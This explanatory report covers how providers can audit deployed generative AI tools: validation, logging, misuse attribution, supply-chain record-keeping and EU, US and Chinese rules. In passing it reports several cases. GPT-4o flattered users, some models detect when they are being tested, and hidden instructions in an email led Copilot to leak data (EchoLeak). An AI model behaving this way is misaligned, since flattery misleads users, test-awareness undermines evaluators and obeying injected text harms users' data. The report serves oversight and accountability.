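# Auditing generative AI tools after release: how providers can validate them, trace their use and report misuse

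## What it means to audit a generative AI tool that is already in use

A generative AI tool produces text, images, audio or computer code in response to a request. Chat assistants are the best-known kind. Most people use them over the internet, so the software runs on machines that users never see, and the operator can change it at any time. The provider is the organisation that develops the tool and offers it to others. A deployer is an organisation that uses the tool in its own work or product, as an airline might for customer service.

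*A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) describes auditing as systematically collecting evidence, weighing it and reporting to the people with a stake in the result, as financial auditors do. It proposes audits of the company that makes a model, of the model before release, and of the applications that people build on it. Of these, only the application audits would run continuously.

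A generative AI tool is auditable if an authorised outsider can check claims about it against evidence. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditability from accountability and auditing. Accountability is the goal of determining whether a system complied with a policy and who answers for it if not, and auditing is the process of determining this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify the actions of an AI agent (a system that acts through other software), both while it runs and afterwards.

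Auditability also differs from transparency, which means that information about a system is available, and from explainability, which means that people can understand how it reached a result. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) points out that a system can lack both and still be open to independent assessment. Developers may be unable to explain a chat model's answers, but if they kept test results, documents and logs, an outsider can still check a good deal. A company can also publish hundreds of pages about a model without giving its customers any way to establish which model answered them on a given day.

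What an auditor can conclude depends partly on how the provider words the claim. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, require four things to be specified before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and dates in question, the records needed to decide the claim and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" does not meet this requirement because it specifies none of them. One proven violation contradicts a claim that every action met a policy. To support such a claim, the auditor needs evidence that the records capture every case and that each case conforms. If a necessary record is missing, the claim is undecidable.

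### Validation, tracking and misuse attribution

Imagine a chat service that answers 10 million requests a day. It has a free app, paying subscribers, and business customers whose programs send requests through an API (application programming interface). It can search the web and read attached files. A retired teacher receives an email that appears to be from her bank and asks her to confirm her details. She does, and loses her savings. The police suspect that someone used the service to write the email.

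Validation means checking that the released system does what the provider claimed and still matches the version the provider tested. For example, if the provider announced that a filter blocks most requests for fraudulent messages, validation would include checking whether the filter was running on a given day at the setting that produced the test results. To verify the claim that a deployed agent is the documented one, Zhao and colleagues require the identifiers for the model, its tools and its controls in the record of the run to match those officially in force.

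Matching versions does not establish whether the system performs well, and people with the same data can disagree about that. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending, had different false positive rates across racial groups (the share of people who did not reoffend but were flagged as likely to). The developer answered that the scores were equally well calibrated across groups. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) attribute the dispute to the lack of an agreed criterion.

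Tracking means establishing what happened and where an output came from. The provider can follow a request forward to its reply, but police who have only an email must work backwards to its source. That requires different techniques, such as hiding patterns in the output. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists standardising these techniques, and using them to assign responsibility for harm, as matters for research.

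Misuse attribution links a harmful use to the account, customer or person behind it. Successful tracking does not guarantee attribution. The provider might prove that its service wrote the email but not know who requested it, or know the account but be unable to tell whether the filter was on. Nian and colleagues describe how attribution fails when one AI agent hands a task to another, because the log records the agent that made the last call but not the one that began the task.

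### One request, from account to stored record

The email came from a request that looked harmless. Someone asked for a polite note reminding a customer to confirm account details, with the bank's current head-office address at the bottom.

The account that a request arrives under is weaker evidence of identity than it seems. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced that one person can stay signed in to two accounts on a phone, each with its own chats, memory and settings. Business traffic is even harder to trace to a person, because a deployer's customers may all reach the service through one API key, the password that a program presents. Only the deployer can then tell those customers apart, and only if it kept records.

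The service placed other text before the user's request when it sent the request to the model. This text starts with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions written by the provider or deployer that the user normally does not see. Saved memories and attached files may follow. Editing one line of the system prompt can change replies to every user. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) describe one such change, in May 2025, that led xAI's chatbot Grok to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Unless the provider stores each version of the prompt and records when it was in use, nobody can later tell which instructions preceded the bank request.

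The service then chose a model. The name on the screen may cover several models, and software can pick among them for each message. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), OpenAI's Nick Turley described a trial in which ChatGPT switched models mid-chat when a conversation turned sensitive, and told users which model was active if they asked. Anthropic went further in June 2026 with a hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5, which Fortune (2026) reported was disclosed in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document that describes its safety testing. Users who made requests about cutting-edge AI development would get a deliberately weakened answer without being told. After protests, the company promised that such requests would visibly go to the older Opus 4.8, according to its statement in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*.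 Its apps now label a rerouted reply with the name of the model that wrote it, but API customers have to configure the switching themselves, according to Anthropic's help pages.

The model's reply is partly random. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less likely to be drawn, and a number called the seed starts the random draws. The same request can therefore produce different replies. A detective who types the bank request a week later and gets a refusal has learned very little about how the model replied on Tuesday. Ezell and colleagues want investigators who re-run an incident to have the complete input, the exact model and system version, the temperature and the seed.

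A safety classifier, a separate model that scores text or accounts for signs of prohibited use, may check the request, the reply or both. Suppose the classifier gave Tuesday's bank request a score of 0.41, and the service refused requests that scored 0.60 or higher. If the provider lowers the limit to 0.40 on Friday, the service will refuse the same request. Without a record of the old score and limit, Tuesday's reply would look like a classifier failure. Providers routinely make such changes. Anthropic, for example, keeps tuning its classifiers to reduce false alarms. It also weighs signs of how far it can trust an account, so identical requests from two accounts may be treated differently.

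To find the bank's address, the model made a tool call, meaning that it issued a structured instruction and other software ran a web search and returned the results. Those results became part of the model's input, although the user never typed them. In the EchoLeak case, researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose confidential data. Ezell and colleagues note that the public accounts omit information an investigator would need to explain why Copilot complied, including the email as the system read it and the intermediate prompts. A log can also record that a tool call happened without recording its contents. Web pages change too, so a link alone may not lead back to what the model read.

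A log is an automatically made, time-stamped record of an event such as a request, an output or a tool call. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes logs as valuable because they link a system's behaviour to particular choices by users. The provider deletes logs after a set retention period. Under zero data retention, a contract term open to some business customers, the provider does not store prompts and outputs once it has answered. Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a field that the log never captures, compliance is undecidable however many other events the log holds. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) stress in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that the evidence usually comes from the system being audited. They add that a record nobody has tampered with may still cover only part of what happened.

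### Why testing before release is not enough

A failure that occurs once in a million requests would happen about ten times a day in the imaginary service. A test with 100,000 prompts has roughly a 90 per cent chance of missing it, and the provider would need about 3 million prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that test prompts resemble real ones. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) add that controlled tests leave out the dynamics of real use and that some models can detect when they are being tested.

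A generative AI tool can also change while it is in use. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug caused the clearing to repeat at every turn. On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from that line, but a broader set of tests later found a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation. The company's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The API was unaffected, so an outside auditor who tested the model there would have missed the real problems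 that users of the product were reporting.

Tests also miss what their designers did not think to measure. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well in offline tests, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI also admitted that it had not focused on how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been much less common a year earlier.

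At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Vadlamani and colleagues contrast teachers who plan lessons with programmers who write software on the same model. When one tool serves so many purposes, a serious change in one of them can barely affect the average. Suppose that 1 per cent of requests to the imaginary service concern medicines, and that it gives bad answers 1 per cent of the time on every subject. If the rate for medicines rises to 5 per cent, the overall rate rises only from 1 to 1.04 per cent, but 4,000 more people a day get bad advice about their medicines.

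### Who wants the evidence

The bank email would bring several parties to the provider's door, each with a different question.

| Who asks | Question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| User | Which model answered me, and why did the service refuse or reroute my request? | A label on each reply, a readable history, a route of appeal |
| Business customer | Does the tool still work in our setting as it did when we bought it? | Notices of changes, version identifiers, repeated tests on the customer's own tasks |
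| Regulator | Did the provider meet its legal duties and keep its public promises? | Documentation, test results, logs, incident reports |
| Court | Did this account produce this text at this time, and can we rely on the record? | Account and request records, with proof that nobody altered them |
| Researcher | Do the provider's published figures hold up? | Steady access to a known version |
| Insurer | How often does the tool cause losses, and who bears them? | Counts of incidents alongside the volume of use |

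Auditors' access to a generative AI tool depends on who they are rather than what they need. In the scheme described by Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's internal teams have white-box access, which lets them inspect the model's weights (the numbers produced by training) and inner workings. Outside researchers and users have black-box access, so they can only send inputs and study outputs. Trusted auditors and some regulators have a level of access between these two, while other regulators have full access.

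Providers and their business customers each hold evidence that the other lacks. A hospital can see what its doctors did with an answer but may never learn that the provider's model has changed. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) asks developers to monitor drift, a gradual change in behaviour, and asks the organisations that adopt a tool to check its safety in their own clinical work. It also warns that data silos may limit monitoring across organisations.

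Record-keeping sometimes hinders researchers. Anthropic required every user of Fable 5 to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reported that some evaluators withheld their private test questions because of this requirement. Evaluators who did run tests found that the model refused some prompts and passed others to Opus 4.8, so they could not readily tell which model they had measured.

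The hardest figure for an insurer to obtain may be the total number of requests. A hundred complaints of fraud is a much higher rate among 10,000 requests than among 10 million, and requests for bank letters are a better base for that rate than requests of every kind. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about exposure, meaning how much a system was used and under what conditions, may be impossible to recover after deployment if nobody collected it from the beginning. The provider of the imaginary service would have to start counting requests before it knew which losses anyone would ask about.

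## Deciding who is responsible for which records

Several companies usually stand between the person who types a request and the organisation that trained the model. A provider cannot promise to give an auditor records that only another company holds, so it first has to establish which company holds which records.

A cloud host owns the computers that run the developer's model. An application builder turns that model into a product with its own name, instructions and user accounts, and offers it to deployers or directly to individual users. One company can fill several of these roles. The imaginary chat service from the bank case handles everything behind its free app itself. But when a business customer uses its API, that customer builds the application and keeps the list of users.

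### What each company can see

The table assumes ordinary commercial arrangements. A company that can see a prompt may still store nothing, for instance under zero data retention.

| Role | Prompts | Outputs | Identities | Model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer running its own API | Everything the customer's program sends | Yes, before the application edits them | The API customer, seldom that customer's users | Yes |
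| Developer of a model that others download | No | No | No | Knows what it published, but not which copies are running or how people have changed them |
| Cloud host that runs the model for customers | They pass through its machines, but the contract may forbid reading or storing them | Same as prompts | The paying customer | Yes, because it loads the model |
| Cloud host that rents out computers | Normally no | Normally no | The paying customer | Normally no |
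| Application builder | Yes, including its own hidden instructions | Yes | Its account holders | Only the name its supplier gives, unless the supplier reveals more |
| Deployer | If the product offers it a log | If the product offers it a log | Its own staff or customers | Often just the product's name |
| User | What they typed, without the hidden instructions | What appeared on the screen | Themselves | At best a label |

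Most investigations need records from at least two companies, because the companies closest to the user know most about who made a request, while those closest to the model know most about what generated the response. These records need something to connect them, such as a request number that each company has stored.

### An abusive image app and its rented model

Evidence can be spread across many places, as it is with apps that turn photographs of real people into fake nudes. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, quotes a WIRED investigation of a network of more than 400 connected domains and apps, many of which posed as language courses or workout coaches. After each download, the app sent a server a unique identifier, the user's language and where the user had come from. The server's response then determined whether the user saw the harmless version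 or the explicit one. A researcher who took the code apart found no clear list of rules, but one trigger appeared to be arriving through an associated advert on Meta's platforms.

Suppose one such app has no model of its own. It pays a hosting company for each picture, and the company runs an open-weight image model, one whose weights anyone can download. A woman finds a fake nude of herself in a group chat, learns from a colleague which app made it, and goes to the police.

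The police start with the app store. Its records show which account published the app, who downloaded it and who paid through the store, but its reviewers saw a workout coach. An officer who installs the app may see the same thing, because she did not click on the advert. Only the app operator's server records which version each user received. It also holds the uploaded photograph, the type of picture the user chose and the account that asked for it. These records are the best evidence in the case, but the operator who holds them also has the strongest reason to delete them.

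The hosting company is more likely to cooperate. It knows which model file produced the picture and which customer paid. If the app sends 30 requests a minute and the police can place the picture's creation within a ten-minute window, a host that stores only times and charges is left with 300 candidate requests, all under the app operator's name. If it also stores pictures, it can probably find the right request, but that still does not identify the user. The app store might supply the user's name if one customer paid a few seconds before that request. The developer that published the model has no records from that evening, but it could help establish whether someone had altered the model.

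Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose and systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images because the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The recitals (explanatory notes) of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) suggest that providers who keep effective control of a system, for instance through a web interface, could be expected to track and report misuse. The app's operator clearly falls under the ban.

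The hosting company is harder to classify. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, gives duties to "operators", defined as providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors (the definition is reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The list does not include cloud hosts. A host that markets the model in Europe might count as a distributor or even a provider, but one that only rents out computers probably would not. The Act also does not change the EU's existing liability rules for online intermediaries. Whether the police find any records at the host may therefore depend mostly on the host's own policy and its contract with the app.

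### What the EU AI Act requires

Under the AI Act, a provider can also be a company that has an AI system or model developed for it and puts it on the market under its own name, even for free. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, gives the example of a company that builds a customer chatbot on another firm's model and sells it under its own brand. That company is the chatbot's provider, even if it accesses the model through an API. People who use a system privately do not count as deployers under the Act.

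The Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an independent safety assessment. A system can also be high-risk because its intended use is listed in Annex III, which includes screening job applicants and assessing people's credit. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation, postponed most duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

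| Duty | Who has it | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12, automatic logging | Provider of a high-risk system | A system that can record relevant events throughout its life | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| Article 19, keeping logs | Provider of a high-risk system | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Same dates |
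| Article 26(6), keeping logs | Deployer of a high-risk system | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Same dates |
| Article 72, post-market monitoring | Provider of a high-risk system | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | On paper since 2 August 2026, in practice with the other high-risk rules |
| Article 53, model documentation | Provider of a general-purpose model | Describe the model to authorities and to companies that build on it | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

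*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logs that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after release, and let deployers monitor the system in operation. It lists minimum contents only for certain biometric identification systems, such as those that identify faces in a crowd. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The provider of a tool that ranks job applicants has no such list, so it must work out whether traceability requires logging the full prompt, the reply and the model version.

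Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's text of *Article 26* both require a company to keep only the logs under its control. If an employer runs a recruitment tool on its own servers, it will hold most of the logs and the tool's provider may hold none. If the provider runs the tool as a web service, the reverse is true. Where each holds part of the record, each must keep its part, but neither article mentions a shared request number that would let an investigator match the two parts.

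Both companies must keep logs for at least six months, but the retention period must also suit the system's purpose, and data protection law can change it. A rejected applicant who first suspects discrimination after eight months would find no logs if both companies had deleted theirs after six.

Under Article 72, the provider must actively gather data on how its system performs when others use it, and check that the system still complies. Deployers may supply these data. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system and inform the provider where relevant. They must also report serious incidents, first to the provider and then to the authorities. The Omnibus dropped a proposed binding template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 72*. That date is three months before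 the first high-risk rules apply.

Article 72 formally began to apply in August 2026, but it can have little effect before December 2027. The text of *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows that the postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the logging and retention duties. Article 72 is in Chapter IX, so it was not postponed. However, it requires providers to check compliance with requirements in the postponed sections. Neither those requirements nor the rules for classifying the systems it covers apply yet.

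Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin will also be exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they never change. The provider of a tool that gets a new model every few months will need to know which changes count as significant. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, is preparing guidelines on the related concept of substantial modification and on how companies in the supply chain should divide their duties.

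General-purpose models, such as those behind chat assistants, can perform many different tasks and come under separate rules. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* requires a provider to document how it trained and tested the model, tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. It does not require the provider to log what people ask the model. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also track and report serious incidents.

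When one company modifies another's model, it can be unclear which of them must update the documentation. Suppose a software firm fine-tunes a general-purpose model by training it a little further on its own data. A small change does not make the firm the provider of a new model, and CMS gives a third of the original training compute as the indicative threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines specify who must then ensure that the modified model complies. If nobody updates the documentation, an auditor could receive a description of the original model instead of the one the customer is using.

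### Why an ordinary chatbot may have no duty to keep logs

Annex III does not list writing emails, summarising documents or answering general questions. A chatbot that its provider offers only for these purposes is not high-risk, so Articles 12, 19 and 26 will not require anyone to log its conversations, even after December 2027. The provider still has other duties under the Act, such as marking the chatbot's outputs as artificial.

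Misuse alone does not change a system's classification, which depends on the provider's intended purpose. The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose. Using the imaginary chat service to write the bank email therefore did not make it a high-risk system. As a result, the duty to log may not cover a chatbot that criminals use every day, even though it covers a recruitment tool that works as advertised.

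General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify because people also use them for high-risk tasks. An employer can paste 40 CVs into one and ask for a ranking. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user, rather than the provider, then determines the intended purpose and may take on a provider's duties. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission puts more weight on how the provider describes its product. It would treat a chatbot as high-risk if the provider's instructions, contracts and advertising present it as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's advertisements showed a manager using the chatbot to rank job applicants.

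The guidelines are still a draft and will not be binding even after the Commission adopts them. But if the final version keeps this approach, many chat assistants could be subject to the logging duty unless their providers consistently exclude hiring, credit and the other listed uses.

Such an exclusion can leave an employer with duties it cannot fulfil. If the employer ranks applicants with the chatbot anyway, it may become the provider of a high-risk system under the European Commission's text of *Article 25*. The original provider would normally have to give the employer documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. But that obligation does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The employer would then be responsible for automatic logging in software that another company runs and can change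 without asking.

### The United States and China

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 12. In July 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a profile for generative AI as a companion to its general framework for managing AI risks. Its many suggestions include keeping a history of tests and writing expectations about security and the origin of content into contracts with suppliers. The profile is voluntary, so a company can ignore it unless a contract or a law makes it relevant.

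Some states regulate the developers of the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All of them must report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that redacts a document it is required to publish must keep the full text for five years. These records concern safety policy and would not help anyone trace a fraudulent email. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

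Congress could override such laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, presented a draft bill to override them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned electricity costs. The Democrats then won both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, although the new Congress could bring a federal standard. For now, a provider has to plan for each state separately.

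China's duties apply to services offered to the public, whatever their purpose. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, also cover companies that offer such services through an API. A provider that discovers a user breaking the law with its service must keep the relevant records, report the matter to the authorities and act against the user, for example by suspending the account. Separate rules on "deep synthesis", which includes generated text, images and audio, require services to verify users' real identities, for instance through a phone number or identity card, before letting them publish anything. These rules also require services to keep network logs. China's Cybersecurity Law requires such logs to be kept for at least six months, but they are records of network operation and security events and need not contain whole conversations.

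An ordinary Chinese chatbot therefore has record-keeping duties that a European one may not have. Linking accounts to real identities would make it much easier for police to find whoever requested the bank email, and also easier to find someone who asked a forbidden political question.

### Downloaded models and resold access

Record-keeping rules work best when the provider runs the model and knows its customers. Neither is true when someone downloads an open-weight model. They can run it on a computer with no internet connection and generate as many images or emails as the hardware allows, and the developer receives no record of it. A developer could distribute the model with software that reports use, but users can run the weights with other software. Download counts are a poor measure of use, since one copy may serve a million requests and another may never run. People also fine-tune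 models to remove their refusals and then share the altered versions.

Some of this happens on Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models and applications. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, describes a European watchdog's investigation, which found that seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. Only 3 per cent of tools had any moderation.

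European law places relatively few duties on open-source developers. The AI Act exempts systems under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, involve a banned practice or fall under the transparency rules. Developers of open general-purpose models are also exempt from the main documentation duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage, and the model does not pose systemic risk. Requiring these developers to keep usage logs would achieve little because they cannot see how others use the models they release.

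Resale hides users from the developer even when the developer runs the model itself. Suppose a reseller buys access to the imaginary chat service and sells it on to 5,000 small businesses, all through one API key. If one of them sends fraudulent emails, the developer sees only a single busy customer with a few suspicious requests. It can block the key, which also cuts off the 4,999 businesses that did nothing wrong, or rely on the reseller to find the culprit. Some resellers also offer models from many developers and switch between them to save money. A small business may then not know which model handled its request, and the developer does not know which business sent it.

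### Three ways to close the gap

One proposal is to require hosts, the companies that run models for customers, to keep their own records. They might have to store each customer's identity, the time of each request and a fingerprint of the model file (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file). They might also have to investigate reports of misuse. In the case of the image app, these records would have kept the best evidence out of the operator's reach.

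A few large companies may matter a great deal in deciding who is responsible for which records. Bot Mutiny's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Among Infrastructure Providers Serving Deepfake Abuse Sites* (2026) describes a peer-reviewed study of 88 sites with AI-generated sexual images of people who had not consented. Cloudflare, Google, Namecheap, WordPress and Protonmail were the dominant suppliers of services such as hosting, domain registration and email. The study covered companies that keep websites running, so it is only indirect evidence about companies that run models. It also showed that outsiders can identify the suppliers with public tools.

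Google responded that it could not investigate without the specific domains. A model host would have the same difficulty with a report that contained only a picture, so if hosts have a duty to investigate, victims and police need a way to give them something they can search for. Privacy is a harder problem, because a host that rents out computers would have to inspect its customers' private work to know what they were generating, and hospitals and law firms pay for assurance that nobody will inspect theirs. A narrower duty could require these hosts to record only who rented which machine and when. Abusers could still move to a host in another country or buy a suitable graphics card.

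A second proposal would make computing providers check their customers' identities, as banks do. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers, including those who buy through foreign resellers. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could assist malicious cyber activity.

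Identity checks on customers who rent computing power suit large training runs, which need thousands of chips and run up large bills. They are less suited to everyday misuse, because one graphics card can produce a fake nude in seconds. To catch an app that makes such images, the checks would have to cover almost everyone who rents a computer, which would be a considerable burden on small hosts and on customers with good reasons for anonymity. Criminals could evade the checks by using stolen identities or shell companies. Even an accurate check would identify the app's operator but not the user.

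The third proposal is to use contracts to pass records along the chain. A provider could require each reseller and application builder to keep request numbers and user records for a fixed period, to hand over the relevant entries after a credible report of misuse, and to impose the same terms on its own customers. Article 25 of the AI Act contains a limited version of this, requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms. This duty takes effect only when the other high-risk rules do, and it does not cover ordinary chatbots.

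Article 25 exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. A developer that puts such a model on a public website may therefore need a written agreement with companies that build high-risk systems on it, even though it may never learn that those companies exist. The licence is the obvious place for such terms, but it gives the developer no way to check whether downloaders follow them.

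Contracts also depend on bargaining power. A small software firm may have to accept a large model provider's terms, while a large bank can insist on zero data retention. Resellers may consider their customer lists trade secrets and fear that the provider will approach those customers directly. Passing on names and conversations also creates more copies of personal data, and each company that receives a copy needs a lawful reason to hold it.

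A provider can reduce these problems by asking application builders for pseudonyms instead of users' names. The builder attaches the same code to all of a user's requests and keeps the list that connects codes to people. The provider can then block one user without learning who they are or cutting off everyone else, and police can ask the builder for the name. OpenAI's API has a field for such a code. The method relies on the builder being honest. The operator of the image app could attach a new code to every request, making one persistent abuser look like thousands of people who had each used the service once.

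## Choosing what to log and making the record trustworthy

Once the companies behind a tool know who keeps which records, each must decide what to log. Developers often learn what they needed to log only after a system is in use, according to the draft of ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI logging reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*.

### The fields of a log entry

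The table shows how the imaginary chat service might have recorded the request for the bank email. The values are fictional.

| Field | Recorded value | Audit question |
|---|---|---|
| Request number | R-5821 | Which entries at other companies concern the same request? |
| Time | 10 November 2026, 14:02:07.318 UTC | Which rules and versions were in force? |
| Pseudonymous account | U-7F3A | What else did this account request? |
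| Model and configuration version | Model M-14, configuration C-209 | Was this the system that the provider tested? |
| Hidden-instruction version | System prompt P-88 | What had the provider or deployer told the model to do? |
| Input | The user's message, saved memories and attached files | What did the user ask for, and what else did the model receive? |
| Retrieved documents | Text of the bank's contact page | Did outside material shape the reply? |
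| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, seed 48213 | Which settings should an investigator use to rerun the request? |
| Output | Full text of the email | Did this service write what the victim received? |
| Classifier scores | 0.41 with a limit of 0.60, classifier K-9 | Did the filter run, and why did it let the request through? |
| Tool calls | One web search, with its query, result and status | What did the system do besides write? |
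| Human overrides | None | Did a person approve, change or release the reply? |

The configuration version should cover everything engineers can change without altering the model, such as the routing rules, the default amount of reasoning and the classifier's limit. The three changes that made Claude Code worse in the spring of 2026 did not alter the model, so a log that recorded only the model version would not have shown any of them.

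Copying a 25-kilobyte system prompt into 10 million log entries a day would take 250 gigabytes of storage daily. The provider can instead store each version of the prompt once and put a 32-byte fingerprint of it in each entry, which takes 320 megabytes a day. It must then keep each version for as long as the entries that refer to it, since nobody can turn a fingerprint back into text.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical health system whose doctors use an AI tool to draft notes after each visit. Months later, its patient safety office notices a cluster of late follow-ups after abnormal test results. To find out whether the tool contributed, reviewers need the health system's records of human overrides, which show how often doctors accepted the tool's suggestions with hardly any edits.

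An entry for a single request also cannot show why the system had its settings. The bank entry records a classifier limit of 0.60, but not who chose that number or what they knew at the time. Ojewale and colleagues therefore want the log to include decisions by people. They distinguish approvals, waivers (permission to depart from a normal rule for a limited time or purpose) and attestations (formal statements that, for example, an evaluation is complete). The entry for each decision records the person responsible, the reason, the systems it covers and the supporting documents. When the imaginary provider lowers its limit to 0.40 on Friday, such an entry would show whether the change followed a planned review or a call from the police.

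### Following an agent across several systems

An agent may take dozens of steps to complete one task, such as paying a printing company's invoice at an employee's request. Those steps may run through several companies' systems, each with its own log.

| Entry | Caused by | System | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | None | Office assistant | An employee asks it to pay the invoice |
| A2 | A1 | Office assistant | It reads the invoice in an email |
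| A3 | A2 | Office assistant | It passes the payment to another firm's agent |
| B1 | A3 | Payment agent | It asks a manager to approve 4,200 euros |
| B2 | B1 | Payment agent | The manager approves, and it instructs the bank |
| C1 | B2 | Bank | It transfers the money |

The money goes to a thief who altered the account number on the invoice. The bank's log shows only a properly approved transfer, so an investigator has to follow the second column back from C1 to A2 and then read the invoice exactly as the assistant received it. This is possible only if every entry has its own number, the number of the entry that caused it and a number for the whole task, and each system passes these numbers to the next. Timestamps alone can't reliably show the order of events, because the three companies' clocks may differ by a second or two and an agent can take several steps in that time.

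The log should record what the manager saw when she gave the approval in B2, as well as the approval itself. If her screen showed the printer's name and the amount but not the account number, she never approved the account number. Each retry also needs its own entry. An agent that receives no answer from the bank may send the instruction again, and without separate entries an investigator could mistake one payment for two, or two for one.

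Companies may be unwilling to show each other their full logs. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each company publish a signed pointer to the relevant entry and a few non-sensitive details, such as the model version and fingerprints of the files involved. An auditor could then confirm that A3 and B1 belong together without reading either company's confidential material.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus makes auditability one of ten principles for managing AI agents, and has a separate principle on traceable identity. The invoice case shows why an agent needs both. Explaining the theft requires a record of what the payment agent read and did, but that record is of limited use if no one can tell whose agent it was. The Consensus lists systems of several agents and supply chains of agents among the areas of ongoing research. The ISO/IEC draft is also cautious, requiring links between entries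 only where they are needed to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible.

### Making later changes detectable

Anyone who can write to a log can often rewrite it. Suppose the classifier had scored the bank request 0.71, but a fault had let the reply through. The provider would have an obvious reason to change the score to 0.41 before the police arrived.

A hash function makes such an edit detectable. It turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, also called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 32-byte fingerprints. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different sets of data with the same fingerprint.

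In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the one before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1), e_i)

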